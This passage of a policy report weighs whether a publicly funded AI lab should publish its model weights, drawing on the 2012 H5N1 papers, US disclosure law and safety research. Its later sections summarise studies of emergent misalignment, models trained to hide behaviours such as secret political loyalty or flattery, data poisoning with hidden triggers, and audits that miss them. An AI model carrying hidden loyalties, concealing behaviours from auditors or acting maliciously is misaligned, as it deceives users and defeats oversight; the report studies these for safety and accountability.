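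The editors agreed to consider the cuts if the flu researchers and health officials who needed the full details could still get them. The government began to design a way to share them. Meanwhile, leading flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of experiment for 60 days, and later extended the pause.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and largely reversed itself, for reasons set out in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). Both authors had revised their papers. One had clarified that the altered virus spread through the air but killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' noses or windpipes. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. They had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in animals. They worried that other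 countries would see the cuts as America hiding useful health information, and would cooperate less on flu. Officials still hadn't found a way to share the details selectively.

The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections. The six dissenters had read the same manuscript and heard the same briefings, including a classified one. They thought Fouchier's altered virus appeared as harmful as the original, and that his paper could soon help someone misuse it. They also doubted that health officials could make much use of knowing the mutations, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

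The government accepted the majority's advice in April, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers included the methods and mutations.

The board favoured publishing by default, with exceptions for information that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm soon, or whose risks no benefit could justify. Even while recommending publication, it advised Fouchier not to add anything that would help somebody build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. If the majority had agreed with the dissenters about what the paper already contained, they would have recommended withholding it under the same principles.

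### From papers to experiments

The board complained that it had received the problem far too late. It wanted scientists and funders to look for dual-use dangers early in a project, well before a manuscript was ready. American policy has since moved in that direction. On 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting, the government issued a policy under which funding agencies would review research on a list of dangerous agents. In 2014 it paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review of such proposals. A 2024 policy combined the two kinds of oversight.

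The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced all of these. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) explains that agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that aims at, achieves or seriously risks outcomes such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be significant. Institutions must check all their life sciences research for such work, even if it involves no listed pathogen. Agencies can still fund doubtful projects after a much stricter review, and people who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

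The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were broad enough to hinder the response to future outbreaks. The government has been less strict with AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy doesn't ban funding for the use of AI in biology, including research done entirely on computers, but that a group of agencies will monitor it.

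A public AI lab should set the danger thresholds that the Johns Hopkins group recommended, but even earlier, before training, because once the model exists, its staff will want to show it off and its funders will want results for their money. Early review will catch less in AI than in virology, though. A scientist who proposes to make a virus airborne can describe the danger in the grant application, but a general-purpose model may pick up dangerous abilities that nobody planned. The lab will learn of those only by testing, so it would need a second review after training.

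### How far the comparison carries over to weights

Flu research and AI models are both dual-use, and publishing either is irreversible. After *Science* printed Fouchier's mutations, no later vote could have made them secret again.

NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four signs that a flu study may need restricted communication: the study has produced a more dangerous virus, the harm could come soon, vaccines and other defences are inadequate, and somebody could misuse the research with little further information and with easily obtained skills, equipment and materials. The first three carry over to AI fairly easily, with abilities in place of viruses and, for example, software repairs in place of vaccines. The board also suggested that scientists might delay publishing until defences were ready, and an AI lab could delay releasing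 its weights in the same way.

The comparison is weakest on the fourth sign. Someone who wanted to misuse Fouchier's paper needed training in virology and a laboratory, and couldn't ask the paper questions. A model might explain a confusing step or work out why an experiment failed, which would supply some of the skill an attacker would otherwise need. It wouldn't supply the laboratory, and only experiments can show how much it would help a beginner. In computer hacking, where a model can write and run the code itself, the attacker may need very little skill.

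A model is also harder to review than a manuscript. The board's members could read a manuscript and point to the passages that worried them, and they still disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. Nobody can read a file of weights that way. Testers can find dangerous abilities in a model, but they can't prove that it has none. A lab also can't simply remove the dangerous parts, as the board had advised the journals to do.

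Selective sharing, on the other hand, should be easier with a model than it was with the flu papers. A scientist who has read a list of mutations can pass them on, but structured access lets researchers use a model without ever receiving its weights. One problem with the board's first recommendation was that there was no workable way to share selectively. An AI lab could avoid that problem by setting up secure access before it finishes training.

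Even the most open outcome in 2012 didn't give the public the virus itself. H5N1 was on the American list of dangerous agents, so the laboratories worked under federal security rules and inspections. The journals did publish instructions that a skilled team could follow, which was what the board had worried about. An AI lab that published its methods but not its weights would be doing something similar, except that its readers would have to spend far more money to recreate the model. Publishing the weights would be closer to sending the virus to anyone who asked, although a copied model, unlike a flu virus, doesn't spread from person to person by itself.

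## Does public funding entitle taxpayers to the weights?

Taxpayers paid for a public lab's training runs, so they might have a claim on the weights even if scientific custom doesn't require release. But "we paid for it" can express several different claims, and a lab could honour some of them without publishing the weights.

### Four claims in one slogan

Citizens own public property collectively, through the state, so paying taxes toward a model doesn't entitle each of them to its weights. This is a problem for the most literal argument for release, which is that the public owns what its money bought and the lab is keeping people from their own property. Citizens own the army's tanks in the same sense, and no taxpayer is entitled to take one. Unlike taking a tank, copying the weights leaves the original in place, but that difference is about how easy the model is to copy, not who owns it.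 Ownership is also an odd reason to put the weights online, because foreigners and companies that paid nothing would get them on the same terms as the owners, who might prefer to charge them.

Campaigners for free access to scientific papers make a different complaint, that the public pays for research and then pays again, through university libraries, to read it. The same complaint would apply to a lab that trained a model with public money and then sold access at a profit, as one of the European proposals would have the lab do. Providing access free or at cost would answer it, whether people downloaded the model or used it through a website. A fee that covers the computing used to answer a person's questions isn't a second payment for the training. The complaint also gives the lab no reason to serve foreign companies, which didn't pay for the training.

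Taxpayers have a stronger claim to accountability. People who fund a lab should be able to find out whether it spends the money well and handles dangerous work properly. They need to see budgets, test results, accident reports and the reasons for important decisions, and some independent experts need enough access to check the lab's account. It does little harm if foreigners read most of this too. Very few taxpayers could learn anything about the lab's conduct from the weights.

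The last argument is that release is efficient, because once the lab has trained the model, another copy costs almost nothing and turning away anyone who could use it is a waste. This is the best of the four arguments for publishing weights, and the only one that is stronger because a release also benefits people who paid nothing. But it depends on total costs and benefits, so it doesn't give taxpayers a right to the weights. Taxpayers also pay for the police, hospitals and armed forces that would deal with an attack, so if a release made attacks more likely, the added cost would count against it. That cost is close to zero for a weak model, which makes the argument strong, but releasing a dangerous model could leave the same taxpayers worse off.

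### What American law gives the public

Works that federal employees create as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States. The online file of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), for instance, is marked as being in the public domain. If federal employees trained the lab's model, anyone who obtained the weights could copy them without infringing U.S. copyright. But the government would have no duty to hand over a copy, just as it has no duty to hand over the army's war plans, which also have no copyright.

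The rule would also make a release harder to control. Meta attached a restrictive licence to its Llama models, but a lab with no copyright would have less to license and therefore a weaker legal basis for forbidding particular uses.

Contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and their staff aren't federal employees, so the copyright rule doesn't cover what they make. *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, 1998) concerned CLERVER, software that Sandia Corporation wrote while running one of these laboratories. It was a video-conferencing program that let people in different places work on the same technical drawings. John Gilmore asked the Department for it in December 1993 and planned to put it on the internet. He made his request under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to give their records to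 anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies.

He lost, for reasons that would matter to an AI lab. Sandia's contract gave the government control of intellectual property made at the laboratory, but let Sandia ask to keep the title to anything it meant to commercialise. Five months before Gilmore's request, the Department had let Sandia claim copyright in CLERVER and kept only a licence to use it. The judge decided that this licence gave the Department too little control to make the software an "agency record". He also found that Sandia wasn't itself an agency, because its managers ran the laboratory day to day. He added that the Act is meant to show how agencies work and make decisions, and that CLERVER would have revealed nothing about that even if the Department had owned it outright. According to a Department of Justice summary, he also ruled that even if CLERVER had been a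 record, the Department could have withheld it as commercially valuable information.

An AI lab could probably keep its weights from being disclosed under the Act if a contractor ran it under similar terms, or if it built on a company's model under a limited licence. A lab staffed by civil servants would have more difficulty, because the government would both own and control what they made. Whether the weights count as a record would then depend on what they reveal about the government, and courts have treated software inconsistently. In 1990 the Department of Justice described questions of this kind as perhaps the most complex ever to arise under the Act. The Energy Department's appeals decision in *Case No. VFA-0254* relied on an earlier ruling that a program is a record if it was tailored to a particular database, but not if it is generic software such as a word processor. Custom-trained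 weights are hardly generic, but they aren't needed to read government files either. The case for disclosure would be stronger if officials used the model to make decisions about people.

If a court counted the weights as a record under the Freedom of Information Act, the lab would need an exemption to withhold them. The Department of Energy (2015) accepts that it must read the exemptions narrowly and prove that one applies. The exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information would be little help to a lab staffed by civil servants, because it protects information "obtained from a person", meaning someone outside the federal government. The main remaining exemptions cover classified information and information that another statute protects. Classifying the weights would keep them from most outside researchers, so it would be simpler for Congress to say in the lab's founding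 law who may have them. Congress should do this before anyone files a request. The Act gives taxpayers no special claim, because agencies must make records available to "any person" who asks.

Rules on sharing government code come closer to covering weights. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025) told agencies to share custom-made AI code with one another, "including models and model weights", and to publish AI code as open-source software "where practicable". The sentence on publication doesn't mention weights, so an agency could argue that it must share weights with other agencies but need not publish them.

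The exceptions are also broad. An agency doesn't have to share or publish code if the law, including export law, restricts it, a contract prevents it, or sharing creates an identifiable risk to national security, public safety or the agency's own mission. The memorandum also doesn't cover the use of AI in basic or applied research, unless the purpose is to develop a tool for the agency, and its definition of an agency excludes government-owned laboratories run by contractors. A public AI safety lab would probably be exempt on one of these grounds.

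Open-access rules leave a similar gap. Many public grants now require scientists to publish their papers freely and share their data. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, point out that a paper can satisfy all these rules even if nobody outside a company can download, inspect or rerun the model it depends on. The rules date from a time when papers, data and code were most of what a scientist had to share.

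### Section 50404

Congress has required some publicly funded models to be shared, though it said little about how. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the requirement, which is part of the July 2025 tax and spending law (Public Law 119-21). The section gave the Energy Department $150 million, available until 30 September 2026. The national laboratories were to work with industry to prepare the Department's scientific data for training AI, and the Department was to use that data to begin "seed efforts" towards self-improving AI models for science and engineering. These models "shall be provided to the scientific community through the American science cloud" to speed up work on new energy technologies.

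"Shall" creates a duty, and the drafters seem to have chosen the word deliberately, since a neighbouring clause says only that the Department's data "may" be used to develop microelectronics. But the duty covers only models developed under this programme, and it is owed to the scientific community, which the section doesn't define and which is smaller than the taxpaying public. The models are to reach that community through the American science cloud, which the section defines as a system of government, academic and private programmes that use cloud computing to support research while complying with legal, regulatory and privacy standards.

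The section never mentions weights, downloads or open source. A scientist who logs in, sends data to a model and gets an answer has been "provided" with the model in an ordinary sense of the word, much as astronomers are provided with a telescope when they get observing time. So has a scientist who downloads the weights from the same cloud. The text permits either, and the reference to legal standards leaves room to restrict who gets what. A researcher would have a good complaint if refused any access to a finished model, but a much weaker one if refused only a copy of the weights.

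The Department of Energy has treated how to provide the models as its own choice. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) acknowledged that the Department must provide the models to scientists, then asked the public how best to do so. The RFI also asked who should hold the intellectual property. *DOE asks for input on AI model development*, a notice from the publishers' association STM, quotes the question, which concerned the rights of the government, the laboratories and their partners. So the Department didn't think Congress had already given the models to the public. The American Institute of Physics read the section as promising access through a cloud computing service.

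The Department's work since then could support both kinds of access. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) describes the cloud as "hosting and distributing" models and data, which suggests both running models as a service and giving out copies. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* describes work moving between machines "under common identity and policy", which suggests that users will log in and follow shared rules. ModCon (2026), the consortium that develops the models, has a team writing model agreements for companies and requirements for protecting data that isn't open. The Department lists its open-weight programme separately. Genesis-Science-1 is due to have open weights because the Department and Arcee chose that, though Section 50404 apparently didn't require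 it.

Anyone drafting a law for a public AI safety lab could copy this clause and leave the lab free to publish or withhold its weights. But if Congress wants taxpayers to have the weights, it will have to mention them explicitly in the law.

OpenEuroLLM, Europe's largest project to build open models, avoids the ambiguity by making openness part of its purpose. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a consortium of 20 institutions, supported by the EU, that is developing fully open models in many languages. It has more than 10 million hours of chip time on four European supercomputers. Nobody needs to argue that taxpayers are entitled to these weights, because the funders set out to pay for models that everyone could download. The models so far are mostly small and meant for comparison, and Tan and colleagues, one of whom has funding from the project, call their quality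 "unremarkable" beside leading open models. An unconditional promise to publish is easier to keep for such models than for frontier models.

### What publicly funded scientists use

The efficiency argument depends on people doing something useful with the weights, and publicly funded scientists are the most likely users. Trišović and Sivaloganathan provide the best evidence on whether public money and open models go together in practice. They analysed 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited at least one of 590 AI models. They used language models to record each paper's acknowledged funders and whether it merely mentioned an AI model, used it unchanged or built on it. They then estimated how funding related to these choices, adjusting for year, field, paper length and industry co-authors.

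About 82% of papers with no identified funding involved a model with downloadable weights. The figure was 5 percentage points higher for papers with only public funding and 3 points higher for those with both public and private funding. Private funding alone made no detectable difference. Papers whose authors thanked a company for cloud credits were 3.8 points less likely to involve an open-weight model, while those whose authors had received hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely. Scientists can choose what to install on a supercomputer, but credits from a model company pay for that company's models.

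These differences are modest. Publicly funded papers tended to involve smaller models, which are more often open, and adjusting for model size cuts the 5-point difference to 2 points. The result for cloud credits loses statistical significance among papers with complete information on the authors' countries. Four-fifths of the papers are in computer science. Because 44% of the papers had no funding section, the comparison group includes many funded papers. The measure of openness also counts papers that only mention an open model. Scientists who already prefer open models may also be more likely to apply for public grants.

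Publicly funded scientists make heavy use of open weights, and many would probably use a public lab's. This supports giving the weights to scientists, but it is a much weaker reason to give them to ordinary taxpayers, who would need hardware to run them.

### What it takes to run the weights

Take a hypothetical frontier model with 2.8 trillion weights. At the usual two bytes each they would fill 5.6 terabytes. Engineers can round the weights off so that each takes only 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality:

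2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

To answer quickly, a model needs all its weights in the fast memory of specialised chips called accelerators. A common kind holds 80 gigabytes:

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 17.5, so 18 accelerators

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and more for each additional user. Accelerators often come in servers of eight, so the smallest practical set-up might be three servers with 24 accelerators. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per accelerator, renting them would cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 for a year of continuous use. Models like Trinity Large, which use only some of their weights at a time, still need memory for nearly all of them. A hobbyist could keep most of the weights in ordinary memory or on a disk, but each answer would take a long time.

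Smaller models need less hardware. At 4 bits per weight, the larger Apertus model needs 35 gigabytes and fits on one accelerator, and the smaller one needs 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. So the more capable the public lab's model, the fewer taxpayers could run it themselves. Companies, universities and governments, including foreign ones, would be best placed to use a frontier release.

Most citizens would therefore use the model through somebody else's computers. The weights may still be worth publishing, because hosting companies could compete to offer the model, and one set of accelerators can serve many people at once, which lowers the price of each answer. But a taxpayer who pays a company to use a publicly funded model benefits less directly than the slogan suggests.

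### Should the state run the model too?

Supporters of "public AI" argue that governments should treat AI as infrastructure, like libraries or the water supply, and pay to run models as well as to train them. Tan and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that promote public AI, call open weights "inert" without computing power, software and people to maintain them. They want public money to fund hosting, further training and data, and public or non-profit institutions to be accountable for the result.

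One argument that publishing a model isn't enough to get it widely used rests on downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million downloads a month. Olmo 3-7B, from the non-profit Ai2, had 170,000, although Ai2 published far more than Meta about how its model was made. But some of LAION's models, which were trained on public supercomputers, were downloaded more than Llama, so a model with public or non-profit origins can still be popular. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, since a single copy can serve one person or a million.

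Some small services already give people access to models on shared computers. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, pools donated computing from several countries to offer models free of charge, and is the main host of Apertus. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project, lets researchers examine and alter the internals of open-weight models without needing their own machines. Governments also have large machines that can run models. ModCon reports that Aurora, an Energy Department supercomputer, produced or processed 1.4 billion tokens with a 70-billion-weight Llama model in 35 minutes, or about 670,000 a second. The run used 2,048 of Aurora's nodes, and scientists compete for time on the machine.

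An obvious objection is that companies already host open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that a company can change its terms or withdraw, and note that Alibaba ended free access to one of its coding tools in April 2026. This argument is stronger against relying on a company's own service than against relying on published weights, because if one host stops offering an open model, another can start. Tan and colleagues also concede that governments have a record of mismanaged technology projects, and respond by citing successes such as GPS and the Hubble telescope, though neither had to keep up with competitors who improved their product every few months.

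Tan and colleagues want the state to host models that are also open, but a lab could accept their argument for hosting and still keep its weights private. Taxpayers would need only a phone to use a hosted service. The lab could make the service free for residents and charge everyone else, which it couldn't do with downloadable weights, and it could still tighten its safeguards. For people who complain that they paid for a model they can't use, hosted access is a better remedy than releasing the weights.

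Giving taxpayers access to the model through an official service, instead of releasing the weights, has its own drawbacks. As the number of users grew, the lab would have to ration use or ask for more money. A government that hosts the model could also read what citizens ask it, and could refuse to let it discuss subjects that embarrass ministers. Tan and colleagues worry about companies collecting users' conversations, and many people would trust their government even less. Published weights offer some protection, because anyone who distrusts the official service can use another host, or their own machine if the model is small enough.

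## What safety research and outside scrutiny would open weights make possible?

Until about 2024, most outside auditors of the leading closed models had only black-box access, meaning they could send questions and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that a rigorous audit also needs white-box access to the model's internals, as well as "outside-the-box" information such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access, and a fully open release adds the data and code.

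### What each level of access permits

A model's answers alone can prove that a behavior is possible, as when a single transcript shows a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) accepts closed models for this kind of proof and for studying how people react to the products they use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box test results also show how the system would behave in practice, which white-box results may not.

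Broader conclusions are harder to draw from a model's answers, because the company may change the model without announcing it, and a filter, a search tool or hidden instructions may affect an answer more than the network itself does. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can recheck the GPT-3.5 result, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of that model.

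Researchers learn more if they can also see output probabilities, which a language model calculates for every possible next word before it produces one. With these, a tester can tell whether rewording a dangerous request makes a harmful answer more likely, even while the model still refuses. Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that provides all of these probabilities.

Some companies offer fine-tuning services that also allow retraining experiments. Betley and colleagues used one in 2025 to discover "emergent misalignment". They trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. But the company decides which training examples to accept, and customers can't look inside the network to see what changed.

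People who hold the weights can do that, and they can also attack the model more efficiently. They can calculate how each small change to a question would affect the chance of a harmful answer, then make the changes that help most, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. They can also retrain the model however they like to check for dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show. But they usually can't work out which part of the training produced a behaviour without the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code.

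### Emergent misalignment, inside and outside OpenAI

The research on emergent misalignment shows what these differences mean in practice, because teams with different levels of access have studied the same problem.

OpenAI's own staff, who had the most access to GPT-4o, studied what changes inside the model when it turns malicious (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). A network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything by themselves. The team therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data to re-express the activity as combinations of 2.1 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They compared the features before and after GPT-4o had learned to give bad advice, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and strengthened each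 of them.

Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The team named the most powerful one "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in the retrained versions. After training on insecure code had made the model misaligned, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment.

White-box research doesn't always require releasing the weights. OpenAI did such research on GPT-4o, whose weights it has kept closed, and a public lab's staff could do the same on their own model. But nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the work on GPT-4o.

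Outsiders could test OpenAI's explanation on other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues in Bonn trained four open-weight models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to a set of open-ended questions were then misaligned, compared with under 1% after training on good advice. Strengthening a single feature in the largest model, without any harmful training, raised the rate to 62%. Weakening features in the misaligned models lowered it to about 1% in the best cases. The explanation therefore seems to hold well beyond GPT-4o.

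In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem asked how common the problem is. They retrained GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 coding examples, making one copy of each model with insecure code and another with secure code to isolate the effect of the insecurity. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored the results from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy described threatening the person with a gun.

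GPT-4o became misaligned, as Betley and colleagues had reported. But only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and those two were among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the open models during training and found that the misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided the misalignment entirely and kept at least 90% of the skill. They couldn't do this analysis on GPT-4o because they had no access to copies saved during its training. Instead they tried slower training, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

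The two outside teams partly disagree. Vetter and colleagues produced misalignment in every model they tried, all of them small, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein got it consistently only in very large ones. Differences in training material may explain this, since Wang and colleagues also found that bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code. The teams also asked different questions, and Schreiber and Goldstein's AI judge agreed only moderately with a second one. Because the weights are public, a third team can run both tests on the same models to find out why the results differ. Other researchers are already using the results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites the two-in-twelve finding as a limit on its own claims.

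### When researchers need the training data

Vetter and colleagues also wanted to know where the malicious features came from. They couldn't search the models' training text because the developers haven't disclosed it, so they searched a million web documents from a public collection instead. The documents that activated the features most were often stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, although training on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The team couldn't check whether the four models had ever seen the stories.

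A fully open release removes that obstacle. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, because they needed its training data and checkpoints. One stage of its post-training used 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. Xiao and Aranguri compared the model before and after this stage on a random sample of real users' questions, and grouped the questions on which its behaviour had changed in similar ways.

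One of the groups contained harmful requests that the earlier version refused and the later version sometimes answered, though the researchers weren't looking for any particular fault. The trigger was a harmless extra instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 requests of this kind, the later version complied about 7% of the time, and the earlier one almost never did. Standard safety tests miss the fault because their harmful requests don't include a word limit.

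To find the cause, they gave every training pair a score:

score = (b · d) ÷ (‖b‖ × ‖d‖)

Here *b* is the direction in which the network's internal activity moves from a refusal to a harmful answer, and *d* is the direction in which it moves from the worse to the better answer in one training pair. A score near 1 means that the pair pushes the model towards harmful answers. Many of the high-scoring pairs were mislabelled, because the automated process that chose the better answers had sometimes labelled a harmful answer as better than a refusal. Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, repeated the training stage, and got 63% fewer harmful answers. Reversing the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing.

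Checkpoints are useful even without examining the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) came with every intermediate version, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve of them, each with 7 billion weights. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39% of the time, compared with 3.9% and 7.6% for the two main finished versions. But training on preferred answers, the same kind of stage that caused the trouble in OLMo 2, had made both versions less safe. Later training only partly reversed this, so an earlier checkpoint gave fewer unsafe answers than either finished version. Anyone with only the final weights would have seen a large improvement and missed the setback. The stages differ in both data and aims, so the comparison can't show exactly what went wrong.

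### Do audits for hidden behaviour need internals?

Access to a model's internals seems most necessary when the model may be hiding something, since asking it directly is unlikely to work, but the evidence for this is less clear than one might expect.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), a group that included Anthropic researchers, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box technique in which another AI wrote many opening passages and the model being tested continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Tools that read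 or altered the models' internal activity did worse than this technique. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from fictional documents, but hardly at all with some others.

This weakens the claim that auditors always need access to a model's internals. Part of the problem was that the investigator, a fairly small model, often made poor use of what the tools found, and a stronger one might get more out of them. The most effective technique also depends on bypassing the chat format, which a company can prevent on its own service but not on a copy of the weights. The researchers could build their 56 test models only because Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, the model they started from.

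### What would a public lab's weights add?

Nearly all of this research used models that anyone can already download, so a public lab's weights would have to offer researchers something those models don't.

Open weights could give outside researchers a more capable model to study than existing open ones. Some behaviours may appear only in very capable models, as emergent misalignment from insecure code appears mainly in very large ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that keeping some models closed could significantly hinder open science, and a closed model with behaviours that no open model shows would be a good example. But open models follow closed ones fairly quickly, so the advantage might not last. A frontier model would also mainly help well-funded groups because of the hardware it needs, unless somebody paid for shared computers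 to study it on. By comparison, Xiao and Aranguri did their retraining on a model with only 7 billion weights.

Documenting how the model was trained would help more people. Outside researchers can trace a behaviour through the training of Ai2's fully open models, but those are far smaller than frontier models, and nobody outside the companies can yet do the same for a very large one. A public lab could also train the same model several times from different random starting values. Michaelov and colleagues say this allows stronger conclusions, because researchers can see which behaviours are accidents of a single run. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for these repeated runs. The lab could support much of this research without publishing its most capable model, by releasing a family of small, fully documented models made by the same methods, though researchers would miss anything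 that appears only in large models.

The lab could also publish models built to be studied. Researchers usually make these by planting a behaviour in an existing model through brief, narrow training, as the AuditBench team did. Xiao and Aranguri cite evidence that this leaves unusual traces in the network, which make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find. A lab that trains models from scratch could mix the behaviour into the main training, giving auditors a harder and more realistic case to practise on, and release a matching model without it for comparison. The lab could also keep these models small, so that publishing them would add little danger even if they were designed to deceive.

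A public lab's frontier weights are probably not among the most useful things it could publish for safety research, unless the frontier model does something important that nobody can reproduce in a smaller or older one.

### Checking a government's claims about its own model

Outsiders may also want to examine a state's model because they don't trust the state. A government could build a model that favours the ruling party or plays down its failures. Civil servants might rely on the model too. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that 64% of American federal employees use AI at least several times a week. The paper is mainly concerned with foreign spies and disloyal staff tampering with the models that governments use, but a citizen might fear the same from the government itself.

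Banerjee and Aarne think political slant is fairly easy to detect. Testers can ask the same questions about rival parties and compare the answers, using only a public chat service. Weights still help because they give critics a fixed copy of the model. If a newspaper reports that the model insults the opposition, officials can't quietly correct the model and then deny the story, and anyone who doubts the report can rerun the test.

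Hidden instructions are a harder problem, and publishing the weights solves only part of it. Most chat services add a system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that users don't see and that isn't in the weights. A government could publish a neutral model and then use the prompt to stop the official version from ever discussing a scandal. Outsiders could catch this by putting the same questions to their own copy and to the official service. A consistent difference on one subject would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove anything by itself, because differences in hardware and software also change a model's answers. The government should publish the prompt as well. Even then, nobody outside could check a separate version that ministries used internally.

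A bias trained into the weights can also be well hidden. Some models behave normally until a particular phrase triggers the bias, and others might favour a person or group without any fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't scheme on their own to serve such a loyalty, but might soon be able to. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a narrow political loyalty in open models. Audits based only on the models' answers missed it unless the auditors knew whom it favoured, while checks of the training data did better.

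Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking both a model's internals and its training data, so outsiders would need a state-built model's data as well as its weights. Planted documents could still be hard to find. In one experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion weights, and a frontier model's training data contains billions of documents. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) suggests that published data would become much more valuable to users if scanning methods improved, or if developers could prove that particular data had produced a particular model. Without such proof, a government that wanted to deceive people could leave the incriminating documents out of the published data.

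*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of scrutiny among the main benefits of open weights, since outsiders can compare a developer's claims with what the model does. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the argument. Still, outsiders could test many of a public lab's claims this way, such as how often its model refuses dangerous requests. People who would never read the lab's reports might trust them more if they knew that hostile experts had tried to prove them wrong.

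### Would vetted access be enough?

Opponents of release who favour structured access are mostly right about planned technical work. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers can run any process they like on a model but can't copy it. In their comparison, this allows every kind of attack, interpretability work and retraining that is possible with the weights in hand. The National Deep Inference Fabric and a European counterpart already offer something similar for open models. If the lab did the same for its own model, and shared its training data under similar conditions, approved outsiders could do nearly all the kinds of experiment described above.

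Vetting works much less well for scrutiny of the state, because the government, or a body it set up, would be choosing who may investigate it. Officials could easily reject the critics with the strongest motive to find something embarrassing by calling them security risks, and the public would have no way of knowing whether that was the real reason. Approved researchers who want their access renewed may soften their conclusions. An independent panel would reduce both problems, but it would still have to reject some people.

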